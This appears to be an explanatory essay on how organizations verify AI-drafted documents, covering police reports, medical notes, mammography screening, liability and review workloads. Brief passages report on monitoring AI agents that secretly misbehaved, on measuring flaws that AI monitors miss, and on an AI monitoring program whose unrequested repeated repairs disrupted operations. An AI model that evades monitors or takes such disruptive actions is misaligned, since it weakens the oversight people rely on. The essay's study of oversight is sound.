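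The planted errors should resemble the ones AI makes. In his experiment with financial briefs, Lijo planted errors such as figures from the wrong period or company. For discharge summaries, the hospital could use a dose from an old medication list, left instead of right, or a missing allergy. It should include omissions, since they are common in AI notes. A fixed share of the errors should be subtle, because a hospital could otherwise inflate its score by planting only blatant ones. In tests of AI systems that review scientific papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that detection generally rose as the planted errors became more blatant.

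*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that even good planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the types of error someone thought to plant. Airports have a similar problem. Buser and colleagues advise them to keep running covert tests, because screeners may otherwise come to assume that a bag is safe as soon as the system reports that it planted nothing there.

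### Squirrels in police reports

Police departments already have a product that can plant errors in AI drafts. Draft One, made by the body camera company Axon, drafts incident reports from the audio of an officer's camera. Axon claims it halves writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). The software works from a transcript, so the officer has to add anything she saw but nobody said aloud.

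Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that inserts "obvious errors" into the draft. In one example, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The officer must delete these sentences before submitting the report or copying the whole draft into another system.

This handles the removal of planted errors well, but it tests very little. An officer can delete the squirrels while skimming and still miss that the draft attributes a threat to the wrong man. If she tries to submit the draft unread, the software stops her, and she can then search for just the silly sentence. The audit records that Axon describes don't include how many errors officers found before their first attempt to submit, so the department doesn't get a detection rate. It could get one if Axon planted realistic errors, recorded the first attempt, and automatically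 removed whatever the officer had missed.

Police departments don't seem to like even the simple version. Axon's chief executive admitted the company was getting "not-great feedback" on it, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group. Absurd errors do occur, though. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) mentions a real AI draft in which a Utah officer turned into a frog.

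A department can also require officers to change 10% to 40% of the words. Axon's software counts deleted and moved words as changes, so moving one 40-word sentence in a 400-word draft would apparently meet the 10% requirement. An officer who got a perfect draft would have to make pointless changes.

Before submitting the report, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it "in detail" and is willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can change the wording. By default, a new user role in Axon's system lets people read transcripts and use Draft One but not watch the video. Unless an administrator changes the setting, people in that role can sign for a report without being able to check it against the footage.

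### The dispute over the first draft

In July 2025 the EFF, a digital rights group, published an investigation that found Axon's Draft One did not keep the AI's original text. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design" because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the product to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft.

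The comparison is weak because an officer who types a report is its only author. If a report drafted with AI contains an invented threat and the original draft is gone, nobody can tell whether the software or the officer invented it. Without the original drafts, nobody can measure how often officers correct the software's mistakes either. The audit log recorded only that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. EFF also reported that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any report written with AI.

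California has since settled part of this dispute by law. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a report written with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from. The law also states that a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which addresses a reasonable worry that lawyers could hold her to words she never approved.

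An early version of the bill, summarized by LegiPlex, would have required departments to keep all drafts. The final version doesn't require them to keep the intermediate drafts, so the records it requires won't show when the officer made a correction or whether a supervisor asked for it.

Axon announced a feature, due in December 2025, that stores original drafts. It is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. Another setting deletes the stored draft along with the footage, which could break the law if the department keeps reports longer than footage. Axon warns departments not to use that setting if they have to keep reports longer than the evidence.

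Researchers could use the stored drafts to measure how often officers catch real errors, without planting fake ones. They could check the first drafts of 500 reports against the recordings. If 80 drafts had a serious error and officers corrected 52 of them, the detection rate would be 65%. The law doesn't require anyone to do this, and it doesn't explicitly require departments to keep the recordings. But before the law, departments couldn't have calculated this rate from their Draft One records.

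### Making a real check more likely

Measuring a review does not by itself improve it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested design features meant to keep people from quickly accepting AI advice, such as asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts that these features made the 199 participants less likely to follow wrong advice, while explanations of the advice did not. Participants still followed some wrong advice, and the features helped most with people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants also liked the most effective designs least. A hospital that chooses review software by staff preference may therefore choose the one that helps staff catch the fewest errors.

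DOCUEVAL, a document evaluation tool from an Australian research agency, requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, *DOCUEVAL*, 2025). The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. Zhang, Lu and Zhu demonstrated it on a single research paper but did not test whether people catch more errors with it.

A reviewer who judges first has to do all the work she would have done without AI. That makes sense for a decision such as an insurance denial, where the doctor can read the record and decide before she sees the software's recommendation. For a long document, a reviewer could instead list what she expects to find before she opens it. Such a list might have revealed that the skin cream company's hazard analysis was missing the cleaning step.

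Linking each statement to its source makes checking faster. If a summary contains 12 facts and each takes two minutes to find in the record, a full check takes 24 minutes. Links that open the right page might cut that to three minutes. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people checked more and relied less on wrong advice when checking was easier or more was at stake. DOCUEVAL also shows the reviewer excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clauses. But links don't show what the AI left out, and a linked passage may be genuine and still not support the claim.

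The question the reviewer answers at the end matters too. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with a click. A hospital could instead ask, "Which medicines is this patient allergic to, and where does the record show it?" If the reviewer copies a wrong answer from the draft, the software can compare it with the allergy list and stop the approval. This works only for facts the hospital already stores reliably, and the questions have to vary, or reviewers will learn to check only the allergy list.

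Smaller queues should help, though there is little evidence on how much. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research center, cites a study in which busy airport screeners began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by only 2% at first, then faster. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which also notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. In a 2024 pathology study that Jarmak describes, time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often, but it made the resulting errors more serious. The cost is easy to calculate, because halving each reviewer's queue means hiring twice as many reviewers.

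A cheaper option is to have software pick the cases that most need attention. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on AI agents that secretly misbehaved. Sending people only the suspicious cases raised detection by about 15% compared with having them review every case, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Ratings that pointed physicians to doubtful AI answers also helped in the 2026 trial described earlier. Neither study involved document review. A 1% false alarm rate also means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless cases.

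Reviewers who see only flagged cases also never find the errors the software missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food aid program. When AI caught every error it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 did so when they added ordinary review, because AI could not detect some types of error. When the researchers assumed that AI caught a smaller share of errors, the figures were 17 and 25.

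A random second review also covers the unflagged cases. A second person rechecks, say, 5% of signed documents without seeing the first reviewer's comments. This adds about 5% to the workload. If she finds errors in six of 200 documents, the error rate in signed documents is about 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. Unlike planted errors, these are real and can include types nobody expected. The estimate is too low if she also misses some errors.

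Two independent reviews of the same documents can be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Say Anna finds 30 errors, Ben finds 20, and 15 of these are the same. Ben found half of Anna's errors, so he probably finds about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 40. Together they found 35, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes that the errors Anna misses are no harder than average for Ben to find. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, more than five remain.

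### When AI checks the draft

The independence assumption also matters when AI checks a draft. If the human reviewer and the AI each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, that share is 20%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, the share is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12%, three times the share under independence.

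Different AI systems seem to miss partly different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not measure false alarms, and anyone who combines the systems has to go through the false alarms from all of them.

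AI checkers also vary widely in quality. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the best systems caught 82% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine learning papers, including more than half of the subtlest errors. But two systems built specifically to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% in that field. A note that "AI reviewed this document" therefore means almost nothing without a measured detection rate.

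How much an AI reviewer looks up also matters. In another part of his experiment, Lijo limited how many of the nine figures in a brief the AI reviewer could look up in the source. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. He used only 25 faulty briefs for each limit, but the result is encouraging for this kind of task. An AI system can check every figure without tiring if it has access to the sources and is allowed enough lookups.

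An AI checker can also fail in ways that make everything look fine. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where AI agents wrote the software for notes, scheduling and payroll. The woman who ran the project was not trained as a software engineer and could not check the code herself, so she used automated tests, monitoring programs and other AI agents to check it. She made the final decision about what went live.

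Several of these checks gave her false reassurance. Some backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. If ten out of 100 checks never run and 88 of the others pass, the reported pass rate is 98%, although only 88% of all the checks passed. In the most serious incident, a monitoring program misclassified normal long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

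The reviewing agents didn't have access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so they could not simply adopt its reasoning. But they came from the same model family as the first agent, and Ferris and Bonilla warn that they may have shared its blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator could also ask models from several companies, which answered without access to each other's responses.

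She did not trust a test just because it passed, so she had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. This is the same idea as planting errors in documents. By the end, her checks covered 69 of 84 items in established security guidance that the project had not used to design the checks. That is a good result for someone without training, but it is a single case, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the system was secure.

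Planted errors can also show how much the human reviewer contributes when AI checks first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss. This combined figure can hide a weak human review. If AI catches 95 of 100 flaws and the reviewer catches one of the other five, together they miss only 4%, although she found only a fifth of the flaws that reached her. Those five may have been the hardest, so a fair test would also give her some of the flaws that AI normally catches.

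## Should a human signature be required where AI checks well?

An organization that measures how well its checks work may find that software catches more errors than its reviewers do. It then has to decide whether a person should still sign every document.

One view is that a person must always sign. Somebody has to answer for the document if it is wrong, and that person should understand the case and be able to refuse to sign.

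Others argue that a signature without a real check is worse than none, because later readers see it and stop looking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are defective. The next reader examines 30% of documents if they are unsigned but only 5% if they are signed, and she catches 80% of the defects in those. Without signatures, 76 defective documents get past her. If a signer has already caught 5% of the defects, 91 get past her. The signature reduces errors only if the signer catches more than about 21% of defects. People who hold this view would drop the signature wherever measurements show that automatic checks do better.

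*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, calls a signature without real review "human-as-shield, not human-in-the-loop". Its author also distrusts automatic checks, because vendors often build the checking software on the same models as the software it checks.

One compromise is to have people review only a random sample of documents, or only the riskiest ones. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, proposed a version of this for radiology in a talk summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

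### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on replacing some human review comes from breast screening. In European programs, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

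The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

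| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that radiologists missed, were 12% less common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, and the whole interval is below that limit, so AI-supported reading met their standard.

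The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have surfaced within two years. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but some cancers would never have caused harm, and treating those only hurts the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were diagnosed unnecessarily.

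The trial supports the compromise of having fewer human readings and using more of them for risky cases. It does not show that a screening program can do without radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. That reading may have mattered. In a study of two versions of a screening model, the older one, apparently the version used in Sweden, gave 12.9% of the cancers found at screening a score below 10. If people had read only the mammograms with a score of 10, they would not have looked at about one in eight of those cancers, or about one in 15 with the newer version.

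*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that tested automatic clearance with 31,301 women. Under this method, nobody read the mammograms that AI rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But 14.8% more women had to come back for further tests, and this increase did not meet the trial's criterion for acceptability. The researchers also ran standard double reading on the same women, so they could test automatic clearance without relying on it.

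Software already works without a specialist's review in at least one other kind of screening. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes, in which an autonomous system found 87.2% of cases of an eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. Both results met the targets set for the FDA.

These results apply to a particular software version and setting. British researchers who tried Google's mammography system at 12 sites had to reset its thresholds because the live images differed from the earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A hospital that drops a human check therefore needs to keep measuring how well the automatic check performs.

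### Why most documents are harder to test

Researchers could safely judge the Swedish change for several reasons. Many missed cancers came to light within two years, whatever the radiologist had concluded. The researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to a comparison group, which showed what would have happened without AI support. The task was much the same each time, and the researchers could count both missed cancers and false alarms.

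Few regulated documents offer all of this.

| Document | How someone could learn it was wrong | What a fair comparison would need |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Compare it with a recording, if one exists | Recorded visits, with and without AI |
| Insurance denial | Have independent doctors read the full record | A random sample of all denials |
| Court brief | Look up the citations and repeat the research | Unchallenged briefs as well as challenged ones |
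| Security report | Repeat the tests, or wait for a breach | A second auditor with access to the evidence |
| Safety case | Find the flaw, or wait for an accident | Many similar systems, followed for years |

For visit notes and denials, the main obstacle is that nobody has collected the data. The data would be much harder to get for safety cases. Suppose one in 1,000 approved designs causes a serious accident within ten years. A regulator would need about 23,500 designs approved under each method, and ten years of follow-up, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new way of checking had doubled that rate. Seeding errors doesn't solve this, because it tests only for known kinds of flaw.

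An organization can also split the review of a document between software and a person. The software can compare every dose with the medication list or every quotation with the published case, and its error rate on that task is easy to measure. The person can then sign only for the remaining judgments, such as whether the treatment makes sense.

### Do people improve on a better AI?

Even a conscientious reviewer can make a good system's results worse. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their results in standard deviations, which allow comparison across different tests. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone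 where the AI outperformed people.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023, and that the combination lost accuracy in making decisions but gained in creating content. Approving a finished document is closer to making a decision than to creating content.

More recent medical results fit the pattern. In a test on rare diseases, *RareLens* (2026) found that an AI system fully succeeded in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and physicians alone in 0.8%. Physicians succeeded much more often with the AI than without it, but still less than half as often as the AI alone. In Rajpurkar's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve average performance, because the radiologists gave its advice too little weight.

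The software's design can help. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which clinicians used a chatbot customized to combine their diagnosis with its own and criticize both. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), trials of this kind have not shown that physicians with AI automatically do better than AI alone.

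A reviewer can add more errors than she fixes. Suppose AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of those but also wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones. In 1,000 decisions she fixes 20 and spoils 19, so the number of errors barely changes. If the AI gets only 2% wrong, she fixes eight and spoils about 20, and the number of errors rises from 20 to about 32. If she can only send a document back for another look, her mistakes waste time but need not add errors.

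A human signer is most useful when she knows something the software doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as the overlap between what the person knows and what the AI knows. When the overlap is large, people tend to count the same evidence twice, because they treat the AI's advice as independent support for their own view. A doctor who examined the patient has information that the AI scribe never received. An insurer's doctor who reads the same file as the software may have only her training to add. The case for requiring a signature is therefore stronger for the first doctor, although the second may still notice an exception that the software is poor at recognizing.

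### The moral crumple zone

Signatures are also supposed to make someone accountable, but the signer can end up blamed for the failure of a system she barely controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the person nearest the failure.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, but newspapers blamed human error. A presidential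 commission described these wider problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

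The concept does not excuse every signer. The Three Mile Island operators made mistakes, and watching the road was the safety driver's job. Blame should depend on what the person could realistically have done. A doctor who has an hour and the full record, and still signs without reading, deserves much of the blame. If the hospital gives her only 36 seconds, it has more control over the outcome than she does.

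People do not automatically shift responsibility to whoever has more control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants oversee a system with the help of software that limited them to six, four, two or just one action. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

### Who answers for an empty sign-off?

Courts and regulators have punished signers, such as the lawyers fined over fake citations, and firms, such as the mortgage servicers and BF Borgers. The head of the document vendor DocX went to prison, but she had directed forgery, so her case is weak evidence of how courts would treat a vendor whose software makes an unintentional error.

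Compensation for an injured person is a separate question. In an American negligence case, the victim generally also has to show that the lack of care caused the harm. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence on the job, and an employer that set an impossible quota may itself have been negligent. A vendor could be liable for a defective product, but *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that AI providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm.

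Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions addresses part of this question. In certain discrimination cases, it divides responsibility between the developer and the organization that used the system, according to how much each was at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule and reports a test of how ordinary people divide blame. In the test, 199 Americans acted as jurors in invented cases, such as a scam with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself.

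An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so the researchers then told participants to divide the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, and the company that deployed it. In the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user 27% to 73% of the time, depending on the method of calculation. A victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault could get $99,000 under comparative negligence, but gets nothing under contributory negligence.

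Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when people or companies use or deploy generative AI without reasonable care, the victim should be able to collect full compensation from any one of them. A patient could then collect from the hospital even if the jury mainly blamed the doctor. But a doctor could also have to pay the full amount if the hospital could not pay.

Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage a reviewer from disagreeing with AI, even when she thinks it is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. They saw the radiologist as more culpable if AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that in earlier work, mock jurors were less likely to hold a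 radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI.

In the newer study Penn State describes, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice, though he made the same mistake in both scenarios. A hospital could require a second reading for its effect on juries, even if that reading caught nothing. That incentive is worrying, although the cases were hypothetical and real jurors hear evidence from both sides.

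Someone must be accountable for the checks, but that doesn't determine who should do them. A company can sign for its automatic checks, publish their error rates and accept liability for the errors they miss. Employees then sign only for what they examined. This keeps someone responsible without asking employees to certify checks they had no time to do.

### Limiting how much arrives for review

A signature requirement is of little use if documents arrive faster than people can read them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes limiting submissions to institutions that anyone may submit to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. If *V* submissions arrive and each takes *L* hours to review, reviewers need *V* × *L* hours. Naito argues that oversight becomes nominal when they have less time than that. The institution still reports completed reviews, but reviewers approve or reject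 submissions in batches, or judge them by the applicant's reputation. The errors they miss then harm other people. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners get less time per application after a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Suppose an office has twice the review time it needs and the workload grows by 30% a year. It runs out of spare review time after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Doubling the staff adds another 2.6 years. If growth is cut to 15% from the start, the original staff can keep up for about five years, and if the workload stops growing, they can keep up indefinitely.

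Under Naito's proposal, each person with a verified identity could make a limited number of submissions. The office would also cap review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and leave unfinished work in the queue. A score based on countable features, such as pages, claims and references, would identify unusually demanding submissions. Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to wait. In one example, the submitter of a very complex application waits 16 hours at an office that checks their identity. Applying these limits doesn't require judging the content, so it takes no reviewer time and AI can't misjudge a submission.

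Naito offers the waiting only to show that such a system is possible, not as a recommendation. Waiting would burden disabled people and those who live far away, while a rich company could pay others to wait. Delay can also deny justice, and Naito accepts that limits on filing would be much harder to justify in courts. Even limits on complexity can fail legally. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule restricting the number of claims per application, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

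Applicants could also use AI to rewrite their submissions to get a lower score. In Naito's simulation, the limits and the score together delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. That advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to beat the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. The three-year figure depends on assumed parameters, so it is not a forecast. The limits on submissions and the cap on review time seem likely to stay effective longer than the score. The preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month in 2026.

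Another objection is that nominal oversight is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Naito replies that the total number of failures matters. If AI triples the number of applications and halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. This reply is good where volume grows that fast, but does not apply to Swedish breast screening, where the number of mammograms depends on the number of women.

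Naito also argues that AI cannot solve the problem by checking AI, because a person would have to verify the checker. This goes too far, since an organization can measure a checker's detection rate by verifying only a sample of its work.

Hospitals and insurers have more control over how many AI drafts they produce. They can stop sending drafts to reviewers once the day's review time is used up, and leave the rest unsigned until they hire more reviewers or show that an automatic check is good enough. This means they don't need waiting rooms or complexity scores.
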